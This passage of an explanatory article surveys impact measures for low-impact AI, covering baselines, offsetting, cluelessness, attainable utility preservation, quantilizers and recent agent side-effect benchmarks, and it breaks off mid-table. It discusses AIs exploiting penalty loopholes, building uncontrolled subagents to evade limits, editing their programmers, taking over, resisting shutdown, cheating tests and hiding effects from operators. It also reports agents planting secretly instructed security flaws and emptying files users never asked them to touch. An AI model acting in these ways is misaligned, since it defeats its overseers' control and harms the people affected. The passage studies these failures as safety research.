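Suppose a broken vase adds 1 to the penalty. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs this penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door adds a second penalty, because saving the vase now departs from the default.

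| Baseline | Total penalty if the door stays open | Total penalty if the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops now, counting only losses | 1 | 1 |
| Stops now, counting gains and losses | 1 | 2 |
| Never acted | 1 | 0 |

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An AI driving a car accelerates along a straight road towards a pedestrian crossing at a red light. If the AI then does nothing, the car will hit the pedestrian. The AI incurred the penalty for this when it accelerated, so it gains nothing by braking.

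The following table shows the result of using each baseline in all four examples. The sushi and vase columns give test results for relative reachability and AUP, while the other two columns are based on argument.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone? | Keeps the vase safe? | Has a reason to close the door? | Safe default on a bend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes | Doesn't depend on inaction |
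| Never acted | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Not if the AI takes over a moving car |
| Stops now | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Krakovna first preferred the stepwise baseline because it did best in the tests. She told AXRP in 2021 that the door example had changed her mind. She now thinks that whether an AI should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of its objective. An open door is only a means of getting to the shop, but a safe vase is the objective of the rescue.

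She proposes using the never-acted baseline and making the task reward protect the result. The agent would receive points for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then lose the agent more points than it saved. The test's history supports the idea that the reward was partly at fault. In the first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward each time, and Krakovna had to change the layout to stop it.

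The proposal is less convincing for a task like curing cancer. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that people want a cure because of everything that follows from it, and that designers could hardly list all those consequences in a reward. Krakovna agreed that this would be difficult and said she didn't have a good answer.

Lindner and colleagues raise three further objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks have no single state that counts as finished. And an agent that continues to earn points after finishing has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

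They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever its success causes, but could undo its other effects. In the shopping example, having the food doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent may close it. The rule works less well in another case discussed on AXRP, in which an AI builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution. The AI's success causes the pollution, so the rule would forbid the AI from cleaning it up.

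Another compromise is to restart the never-acted comparison each time the agent earns a reward, so that it takes completed work as given but still has a reason to tidy up between rewards. Krakovna told AXRP that this kind of reset felt "a bit hacky". Naiff and Goel consider letting the agent plan over a limited period and compare the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. The agent would then close a door it had opened a minute ago, but would have no reason to demolish a ten-year-old bridge. The right length for the period would depend on the job, and the agent would still overlook effects that appeared after the period ended.

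### Every act changes the weather

All these baselines except the starting state require predicting what would otherwise happen. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they alter everything, so such predictions soon fail. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. This can change the weather, which can delay a conception by a few seconds and lead to the birth of a different child. That child will affect other people, and the futures with and without the lifted finger will grow further apart.

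So no act is strictly neutral compared with the world in which the AI never acted. Arbital points out that an impact penalty could then be useless, because every action would incur the same maximum penalty. If the air molecules will end up somewhere else whatever the AI does, the penalty wouldn't deter it from sending them where it wants, even by deliberately causing a hurricane.

Lindner and colleagues point out that adjusting μ doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to let the AI act still doesn't distinguish serious harm from ordinary chaos. They think the problem is worst when routine actions, such as moving about, have chaotic effects. By contrast, a heavy penalty on firing a weapon would hardly interfere with an AI's work, because it rarely needs to fire one.

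Describing the world in less detail helps only a little. An AI that ignored individual air molecules would still notice whether it rained in London next month, which its own movements might determine. A more advanced AI might also replace its designers' description of the world with a more detailed one that helped it make better predictions.

### Counting only predictable effects

Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as high impact, since many minor events could have changed the result of such a close election.

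One proposed answer is to count only the changes that someone could have predicted beforehand. Suppose Alice has a 50 per cent chance of winning an election as far as anyone can tell, whichever breakfast the AI makes. The choice of breakfast doesn't change that probability, so it is neutral by this measure, even though it decides the election. If the AI bribed enough voters to raise Alice's chance to 99 per cent, the difference would be 49 percentage points. The measure would also distinguish a butterfly that happens to set off a hurricane from an AI that steers a hurricane into a city.

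Arbital objects that this seems to confuse the world with what one knows about it, and might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Whether it would depends on what the AI has to predict. Suppose the poison gives each of 100,000 people an extra 0.1 per cent chance of falling ill. If the AI looks only at the largest change for any one person, it will measure only a tiny impact. If it predicts the total number of people who fall ill, it will expect about 100 extra cases. The designers can therefore deal with this example by including totals, if they think of the right ones.

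It's harder to deal with an AI that benefits from its own ignorance. If it is penalised only for harm it can foresee, it has a reason not to investigate what its plans might do, and to prefer plans whose harms are hard to trace. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI could even alter its model of the world so that the model predicted a low impact. Companies can have a similar reason to avoid testing their products, which the law addresses through the idea of negligence. Designers could have a separate model make the predictions, but that model would have to be good enough to understand the AI's plans.

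The opposite problem arises when the AI predicts too well. Suppose it understands the voter so well that it is 99 per cent sure apricots will elect Alice and biscuits will elect Bob. If the voter would have had biscuits without the AI, serving apricots has an enormous impact. If the AI had only apricots to serve, it would have to refuse to make breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their approach is easier when the AI's ability to predict is limited. Lindner and colleagues expect the pressure to do nothing to grow as AIs get better at prediction, but they don't want to limit that ability, because an AI needs it to avoid harm.

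Some of this added caution is reasonable. If someone knows that making a bowl of apricots for breakfast will decide an election, the choice is no longer morally neutral. But an AI that could predict which children would be born after each of its movements would also be penalised for differences that hardly anyone thinks it should prevent. Predictability is therefore only a rough guide to whether an effect matters, and it becomes less useful as the AI's predictions improve.

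### One possible world or an average of many

Researchers also disagree about how to treat chance events. Lindner and colleagues discuss Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single sequences of events. The AI would average over all disturbances unrelated to it. The weather would be about equally unpredictable whether or not the AI acted, so most chaotic effects would disappear from the comparison. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned this idea into a working impact penalty.

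Krakovna and colleagues give an example that counts against using averages. A robot is in a room with a vase, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a person will walk in and knock the vase over. The robot should let this happen if the person comes, and should leave the vase alone if nobody does.

An average can't enforce both. Suppose the robot stops the person every time, but breaks the vase itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase then breaks 10 per cent of the time, as often as if the robot did nothing. A penalty based on that probability alone would be zero, even though the robot always does the wrong thing when the person comes and sometimes does when nobody comes.

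Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened on that occasion. In a computer simulation, they can do this by repeating the run with the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it outside a simulation. In the real world, the robot's own movements might also affect whether the person comes in, so the robot may have no way to find out what would have happened.

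The two proposals therefore suit different effects. An average is more useful for next year's weather, which nobody can predict for a particular day, while a specific comparison works better for a person who is already reaching for the door handle.

### Do unforeseeable effects cancel out?

Philosophers call a more general form of this problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He argued, roughly, that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, and so no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us to act. Since an adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us, he concluded that consequentialism is inadequate.

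One response is that unforeseeable effects cancel out *in expectation*. Suppose a robot can pass a vase on the left or the right. Either route might set off a hurricane in 50 years, and there is no reason to think one is more likely to than the other. If the chance is one in a million for each route and the hurricane would do a billion points of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 points either way. The choice is therefore neutral in expectation, though one route may turn out to be far worse.

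In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts this reasoning for what she calls simple cases, but argues that other cases are complex. In a complex case, there are specific reasons to expect an act to have certain indirect effects, but some of these reasons count for the act, others count against it, and they don't mirror each other. For example, a programme that gives out mosquito nets saves children's lives and may change the size of the population. A larger population might put pressure on water supplies, or it might produce more scientists and a stronger economy. These possibilities don't cancel out, because there are no equally good reasons to expect the same effects from withholding the nets.

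Not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is different from knowing that it is neutral. Suppose the best available estimate is that a plan's long-term effects are worth between −50 and +80 points. Now add a guaranteed benefit of 1 point. If the original plan were neutral, the new one would be good overall. But the new plan's value lies between −49 and +81, so it could still be harmful or beneficial. An AI that assigned the original plan a value of zero would be assuming something nobody knows.

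Some philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single figures. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) notes that some people find theories of imprecise credences hard to grasp or doubt that they make an important difference. He describes cluelessness without them and argues that the problem is real and that the standard tools of decision theory can't handle it.

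*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, designers can't assume that effects will cancel out, even when the choice is between passing a vase on the left or on the right.

Several replies to Lenman are more optimistic. An essay with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgements about expected value. It also argues that what matters and whether we can reliably track it are separate questions. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that our ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds.

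Dorsey's reply may save consequentialism, but it doesn't help a designer decide which effects an AI may ignore. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more useful because it argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. A designer could therefore assess the practice of making breakfast on request over many thousands of mornings. Some of those breakfasts will change who wins an election, but there is no reason to expect them to favour one side.

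Cluelessness applies to inaction too. An AI that stays still also affects who is born, because different people would have been born if it had moved. So these arguments give no reason to think that inaction is neutral in the long run, though it can still be a sensible baseline for deciding which effects an AI is responsible for.

The appeal to patterns works best for small, common actions whose distant effects have no particular tendency. But a cure for cancer would let patients live longer, which would change pensions, families and the size of the population in ways people can partly foresee. Some of those changes would probably be good and others bad, so an AI couldn't dismiss them as chance effects that cancel out.

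## Does minimising impact work for a powerful AI, and is such an AI still useful?

Even if designers settle on a baseline and a way to treat unforeseeable effects, their impact measure will give some plans the wrong score. This may not matter much with a weak AI, which considers few plans and will probably never come across the wrongly scored ones. A powerful AI searches far more widely, and the penalty gives it a reason to prefer plans wrongly scored as low-impact.

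Suppose the measure gives a low score to one in every million harmful plans. An AI that considers 100 harmful plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one with a low score, while an AI that considers 10 million will find about ten. The second AI will also tend to prefer these plans to ones whose impact really is low, since it can often achieve more by taking whatever it needs from other people.

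Arbital calls one form of this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". When designers block a bad plan, the AI may next choose a very similar plan that the definition of impact doesn't cover. The AI will also have options that its designers never imagined, and will gain more of them as it becomes more capable, so an impact measure that passes every test can still fail later.

Capping the task score, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, makes loopholes less valuable. If the best possible score is 1 and an ordinary plan earns 0.99, no loophole can add more than 0.01 to the task score. But an AI that always picks the highest total will use a loophole even for a gain that small, unless the penalty for using it is larger than the gain.

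### Freezing the world in place

An impact measure that compares the world with a baseline can give an AI a reason to force everything to stay close to that baseline. Arbital describes the hypothetical case of an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep all matter outside human bodies as close as possible to where it would otherwise have been. Another AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In a less extreme case, an AI uses its first task to install a weather-control system so that its later tasks won't disturb the weather.

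Here, acquiring such power reduces an AI's penalty, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein hoped the penalty would deter the AI from acquiring it. Suppose an AI expects its ordinary work to disturb the weather by 5 points over the coming years. If a control system would add 2 points of impact but prevent 4, the total would fall from 5 to 3, so the AI would build it.

Turner answered this in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), arguing that trying to make an agent "stay put" is the wrong idea and leads to this kind of stasis. His proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures the agent's power to change the world rather than how much the world has changed. An AI with machines in every galaxy could pursue almost any goal far better than before, so AUP should penalise it heavily even if it kept the stars still.

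This is a good answer to the galaxies and the weather machine, provided that the measure captures all the power the AI has gained.

### A second agent that the measure leaves out

AUP limits an agent by measuring what it could achieve through its own actions. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong showed that an agent can get round this limit by building a second agent that it doesn't control. The second agent may be very powerful, but its abilities don't count as the first agent's.

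Including them is difficult because AUP would have to measure how well the second agent could pursue other goals. Armstrong compares an agent with a fixed program to a boulder rolling past a button. The program fixes the agent's course just as momentum fixes the boulder's, so asking what the agent could do with other goals makes no more sense than asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn and press the button.

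Whether the trick works depends on what the measure penalises:

| What the measure penalises | Does a second agent get round it? |
|---|---|
| Gains in the first agent's abilities | Yes, for the most part |
| Losses in the first agent's abilities | No |
| Both | It can get round the limit on gains, but not the limit on losses |

Losses of ability are harder to hide from the penalty. Suppose a robot gives its only pair of legs to a second robot. The first robot can no longer reach some places, so it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the second robot under its command, but then it really has kept the ability to get things done in those places.

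Armstrong concluded that second agents undermine AUP more than relative reachability, which penalises only lost options. Naiff and Goel add that relative reachability isn't safe either, because a powerful enough agent can cause great upheaval and still keep its options open. The agent may not need to build anything, since it could persuade a person to do the work, a loophole that coarse-graining doesn't have.

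Turner's best reply, also from 2020, was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. An agent would build a powerful helper because the helper makes it better able to achieve that goal, so penalising that improvement should remove the reason to build one. Armstrong and another reader then found a loophole in how the new formula treated inaction. Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that the underlying fault is that an agent can restrict its own future actions and so change what the formula measures. But he doubted that this problem would defeat AUP, because critics had declared it doomed several times before and he had been able to change the design each time.

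Another researcher objected that the new version can't prevent ordinary side effects, even in principle. Breaking a vase doesn't affect a robot's ability to deliver parcels, and the new version no longer has the auxiliary goals that might have protected the vase.

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the real difficulty was responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is to blame depends on Carl's age, among many other things. The reader expected a reliable measure to need similarly complicated rules about who is responsible for whose actions. Turner called responsibility a "red herring" and maintained that the solution is conceptually simple.

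### AIs that share a job

A measure can also fail when two AIs already exist, have the same job, and either would do all of it if the other stopped. Arbital, which credits Armstrong with noticing the problem, points out that each can then regard its own impact as almost zero. If either AI alone would finish the job 99 per cent of the time, adding the other raises the chance of success by only about 1 percentage point, even though the two together raise it from zero to almost 100 per cent.

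An AI could build its own backup for this purpose. Designers might respond by including the effects on later jobs in the penalty for building it. But Arbital warns that an AI that minimises its impact over many jobs has new reasons to interfere. It might build the weather machine, or influence its programmers to give it less disruptive work.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention the related risk that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. If 1,000 AIs each increase a city's water use by 0.1 per cent, the city's water use doubles. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. In the backup case, each AI would then compare its actions with a world in which the other AI was off and nobody else did the job, so it would have to count the whole job as its own impact.

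Indifference helps the city less, because each AI's share of the water is still tiny. Designers could compare a world with all 1,000 AIs running to one with none running, but someone would have to know which AIs to include. Armstrong and Levinstein describe their proposal as a patch, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it's unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

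### When the AI's model of the world changes

An AI's estimate of its impact depends on its model of the world, which changes as the AI learns. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who once thought private blasphemy was very important but, after losing their religious faith, thinks it hardly matters.

In one of the two possible failures Arbital describes, designers define impact as the movement of atoms, but the AI later adopts a theory of physics that contains quarks and no atoms. The impact measure may then give every plan a score of zero.

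An impact penalty can also work early in training and fail later. At first, the AI may have a simple model in which most actions leave most of the world alone, so it behaves as its designers hope. Later it learns that every action affects everything at least slightly, since weather is chaotic and even a small disturbance can change it. The penalty then no longer distinguishes between the AI's plans. The AI might not learn how far its effects spread until it is too intelligent for people to shut down.

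One remedy would be a measure of distance that works in any model, whether the model contains atoms, quarks or chess pieces. According to Arbital, this is possible but far from trivial. Turner's approach may help, because its goals need not refer to particles. Naiff and Goel suggest waiting until the AI has a good model of the world, then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact. Training the classifier wouldn't change the model, so it couldn't alter the AI's concept of impact.

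This approach would work best for an AI that stopped learning once people began to use it. If the AI kept learning, designers would have to recheck the classifier whenever the AI's world model changed much. The AI might also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. In 2023, Naiff and Goel knew of little research on the problem of changing world models, which they considered as important as finding the right baseline or impact measure.

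### Lowering the penalty until the AI acts

Shah doubted that an impact measure could be objective, safe and useful all at once. Even if designers had a reliable measure, they would have to choose μ, the penalty strength. The obvious procedure is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why lowering μ step by step may be dangerous. Designers might lower it a million times without any result, and then the next step might take the AI past the safe range. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step size can skip the safe range in this way.

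In an invented example, an AI can do nothing, carry out a modest plan with a task score of 0.6 and an impact of 1, or take over the world for a task score of 1. The table shows the total for each option and lists the takeover twice, once with a measured impact of 10 and once with a loophole that reduces the measured impact to 1.5.

| μ | Do nothing | Modest plan | Takeover, impact 10 | Takeover, impact 1.5 |
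|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −9 | −0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0 | −0.05 | −5.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.955 |

If the takeover has an impact of 10, the AI chooses the modest plan whenever μ is between about 0.044 and 0.6. Designers who started μ at 10 and lowered it by 1 each time would go from 1 to 0 and miss this range. If they halved μ each time, they would reach 0.3125 and get the modest plan.

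If the takeover has an impact of only 1.5, the modest plan is never the AI's best option, so lowering μ in smaller steps doesn't help. The AI does nothing until μ falls to about 0.67, and below that it takes over the world.

Turner has proved that a safe range exists under certain conditions. For example, suppose task scores run from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and the scores of the satisfactory plans differ by at least 0.3. Designers will then get a satisfactory plan at some value of μ, and can lower μ to a third of that value before any catastrophe becomes the best option. They still have to start with a high enough μ, so Turner suggests using the impact of making one paperclip as the unit.

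This solves the problem of step size, but it requires a measure that gives every catastrophe a far higher score than any useful plan. Loopholes like the one in the last column of the table break that condition.

Armstrong and Levinstein had a more basic worry, that perhaps no useful act has a low impact. The mere news that an AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. If the AI could predict this, it would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't.

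Christiano thought low impact would matter most if people could build an AI that quickly transformed the world, had all decided not to, and were mainly worried about doing so by accident. He found this situation coherent but unlikely.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati's 2026 version of AUP penalises an action when weaker AI models, used as overseers, score it differently from a cautious default. The AI chooses the action with the best score after subtracting μ times the penalty, and designers don't have to find the right μ in advance.

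The method then records a loss, which is 1 if the action did something unacceptable and 0 if it didn't, and adjusts μ:

new μ = old μ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the rate of violations that people will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a violation raises μ by 0.285 and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen acceptable actions therefore cancel out one violation, so μ stays level when one action in 20 is a violation, which is the target rate.

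The guarantee relies on μ having a ceiling. Overman and Bayati prove that once μ reaches some finite value, M, the AI always chooses the default. They assume that the default is harmless, so μ then starts to fall again. Since each violation pushes μ up and μ can't rise much beyond M, the number of violations is limited too. If μ starts at μ₀, then after n actions

average loss ≤ α + ((M − μ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n.

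If M is 3, μ starts at 0, and α and η are as before, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI faces.

The proof assumes that somebody learns immediately whether each action was a violation. Delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly. The proof also assumes that the overseers score every other action at least a little differently from the default. If they can't tell a harmful action from the default, its penalty is zero and no value of μ will prevent it. If they can barely tell the difference, μ has to become very large. For a harmful action worth 1 point more to the AI than the default, μ must reach 2 if the penalty is 0.5, but 1,000 if the penalty is 0.001.

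Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote a minimal, a moderate and a thorough solution to each, with the minimal solution as the default. When writing the thorough solution, the agent had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a secret instruction to include a security flaw. Ten overseers, all running a weaker model, scored each solution after seeing only a few files from the project.

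| Method | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

They also used a text adventure game in which the AI could behave unethically to get ahead. With no penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 per cent and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5, not much more than the 35.0 the AI earned by always choosing the default.

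The method controls the rate of violations. In another test, Overman and Bayati suddenly raised the chance of a secret instruction from 20 to 80 per cent, and the violation rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target. With an alternative based on majority votes, the rate went well above the target.

The results for usefulness were more disappointing. With a target of 5 per cent, the AI solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the software problems than it did with minimal solutions, when the largest possible gain was 17 points. This may be partly because the AI is penalised for any difference from the default, even when the overseers think its solution is much better than the minimal one.

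A target rate is also the wrong kind of protection against catastrophe, and Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to very rare disasters. A company may be able to tolerate flaws in 5 per cent of its code changes and repair them later, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to raise μ afterwards.

### Allowing one large effect

Designers could exempt the one effect they want instead of weakening the whole penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein first consider exempting the content of a message the AI sends. The penalty would then compare a world where the AI is on with one where it is off, with people receiving the same message in both. This would restrain the AI's other ways of influencing the world, but the message itself could still be dangerous.

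Armstrong and Levinstein then describe a safer version for stock-market advice. If the AI is on, it picks one of 1,000 stocks, and if it is off, a machine picks one at random. Later, the owners announce whether their stock did better than all the others. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so the owners could announce a win even if the AI were off. The AI has to make the world after its own winning pick resemble the world after a lucky one. They call this a "probability pump", because it makes a good result more likely but produces only results that could have happened without the AI. For the same reason, it's much less useful for a task like curing cancer, where a random guess has almost no chance of success.

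One proposed scheme uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser that will deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So Alice supplies only the x-coordinate and Bob only the y-coordinate. Each considers only worlds in which the other is off, where its coordinate alone cannot aim the laser.

Suppose the laser can point at any square on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and only one square contains the asteroid. If an AI is off, its coordinate is random. Each AI earns 1 point for supplying the correct coordinate, μ is 10, and R is the change in the chance of a hit.

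| Who supplies coordinates | Chance of a hit | R, compared with both coordinates random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, who assumes Bob is off | 1 in 1,000 | About 0.001 | About 0.99 |
| One AI supplies both | Certain | About 1 | About −9 |

Alice calculates that the laser will almost certainly miss anyway, so she gives the correct x-coordinate. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. Neither has an incentive to escape or take over the world, because that would have a large impact even if the other AI were off.

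The scheme fails if the AIs can find out about each other. If Alice and Bob were mobile robots, Alice might meet Bob and still have to act as though he were off. She would need an elaborate explanation for what she was seeing, and Armstrong and Levinstein say her behaviour would then become undefined.

They considered having each AI work out general rules, such as "don't take over the world", assuming that the other AI is off. It would then build a robot that followed these rules whether or not the other AI was on. But a rule can work when the other AI is off and fail terribly when it is on. Their example is "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which counts as low-impact as long as the other AI is off. This rule looks obviously artificial to people, but philosophers have struggled for decades to say what makes a category natural.

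The laser also shows the drawback of making AIs indifferent to one another. Indifference stops each AI from using the other as an excuse, but it also makes each AI ignore any effect that requires both of them. The laser's effect is good because people chose the target, but nothing in either AI's calculation would prevent a disaster that required both AIs.

### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

In all these schemes, the AI still looks for the plan with the highest total. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed an AI that searches less hard, called a quantilizer. It starts with a *base distribution*, which is a set of plans, such as those people might suggest for a job, with a probability for each. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top ones whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

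As a result, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Expected harm can't rise by more than the same factor, even if the designers haven't measured or imagined the harm.

Suppose people would be equally likely to suggest any of 10,000 plans, and exactly one would cause a disaster. In the worst case, that plan also has the highest score.

| Method | Plans it picks from | Average rank of the chosen plan | Chance of disaster |
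|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10,000 | Top 50% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1,000 | Top 5% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | Top 0.5% | 1% |
| Always the best score | 1 | Best | 100% |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets most of the benefit of a careful choice with a small fraction of the maximiser's risk. It needs no list of side effects because the base distribution already reflects what people would normally avoid. For example, few people asked to fetch a parcel would suggest burning down the warehouse.

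But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would cure cancer, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of picking it, and harmful plans can then become a billion times as likely as in the base distribution. The guarantee also weakens with repeated choices. If an AI makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10 billion times as likely. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks that people could do themselves with some luck, and becomes less suitable the further the AI has to go beyond what people would try.

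### Ranking effects for people to check

Under Arbital's compromise, the AI only reports its largest effects to its operators, so the designers don't have to choose μ. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI could ask for feedback when an impact score is high, especially when the score conflicts with the reward for the task.

If the operators could veto its plans, an AI might still try to evade the measure, because it would do better with plans whose effects ranked too low for anyone to check. Arbital also warns against an AI seeking out effects that its programmers are likely to approve by mistake. Designers could reduce these risks by having a separate system rank the effects.

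The operators also need a way to stop a plan they wrongly approved. Arbital describes "abortable" plans, which the AI designs so that people can stop them partway through with little lasting impact. For example, if an AI used self-copying machines to paint a car, it would give every machine, including the copies, a quiet self-destruct function.

### Checking whether a procedure favours some goals over others

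Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, doubts that impact penalties will do much to make AI safe, but thinks their mathematics could have another use. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), he points out that designers usually add the penalty to an AI's training signal, which is little help if the AI ends up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. And if the penalty had to cover everything people care about, he doesn't see what it would add to a good description of their values.

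He proposes dividing an AI into its goal and the procedure it uses to pursue that goal. Designers would check the goal separately, for example to see whether it makes the AI willing to accept correction. They would then test whether the procedure was *value-neutral*, meaning that it served many different goals equally well. Calling a procedure value-neutral does not mean that its effects are morally neutral.

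To test a procedure, designers would calculate how much better it achieves each goal than doing nothing would. AUP is based on the average size of these changes, while Hubinger's measure uses their standard deviation, which shows how much they vary between goals. The table gives an invented example with gains on a common scale.

| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in revenue | 10 | 18 |
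| Gain in patients' health | 10 | 9 |
| Gain in public trust | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 6.2 |

The average is the same for both procedures, but B is much better at raising revenue than at the other two goals. Hubinger worries about AIs that are good at pursuing whatever is easy to specify. If many people and companies used procedure B, goals like revenue would gradually win out over goals like trust, even if every AI was trying to do what its user wanted.

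Readers objected that some goals are easier than others for any procedure, so even a fair one would produce far more paperclips than perpetual motion machines. They also objected that an AI might behave neutrally only during testing. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the procedure the AI runs, not its output, but he accepted that an AI that plans ahead might still cheat. Shah doubted that designers could cleanly separate an AI's goal from its procedure.

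A neutral procedure may still be dangerous. One reader noted that avoiding shutdown helps almost every goal, so it hardly affects the standard deviation. A procedure that resisted shutdown equally well whatever its goal could therefore pass Hubinger's test, although AUP was designed to penalise such resistance.

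## What current AI agents show about unrequested effects

Most of the evidence so far comes from small puzzles or from arguments about AIs that nobody has built, but researchers have recently begun to study the AI agents that people use at work. These agents are language models with tools that let them edit files, run commands, send emails or change database records. Their side effects are mostly mundane, such as an emptied file or an email to the wrong customer. These effects are also unusually easy to study, because researchers can give an agent a copy of a computer system, let it work and then inspect everything it changed.

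### Three ways to count side effects

The simplest method compares the system before and after the task and treats every unexpected difference as a fault. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use it in EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop. An agent fails if it changes any item outside the goal, even if it does everything the user asked. This applies the view that impact can be measured as change in the world. It works because EffectWorld contains only things like emails, meetings and orders, so nobody has to decide whether changes such as the movement of air molecules count.

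But under a strict comparison, an agent fails if it changes anything else, even if the change doesn't matter. Moving an unrelated meeting by one minute counts as a failure, just as deleting it does.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised and count any other change as "collateral damage". The only general exception, and so the only effect they treat as neutral across tasks, is marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying.

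The researchers acknowledge that SABench measures whether a change was authorised, not whether it did harm. They also asked three people to judge 106 changes without seeing how SABench had classified them. There was a clear majority on 78 of the changes, and it matched SABench's classification on 72. In the other six cases, SABench had classified the change as unauthorised but the majority thought it was fine. There was no clear majority on the remaining 28. Across all 106 changes, 75 of the 318 answers were "unsure".

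The measured rate of side effects also depends on which changes the rule counts. Under the strict list, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 13.3 per cent if an agent may do anything to an item it has permission to change, and to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible to outsiders count. The agents' recorded actions are the same in each case, which supports the view that neutrality can't be defined without human values. The choice of rule matters less for comparing models, because their ranking was similar under every rule.

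A third method is to test for one specific harm in each task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for 150 coding tasks, each of which also has a test for success. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. This method ignores harmless changes, but it also misses any harm the researchers didn't think of and any that the agent reverses before it finishes.

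### How often agents cause them

Chen and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents completed nearly all the tasks, but in more than half of all runs they both completed the task and caused harm.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
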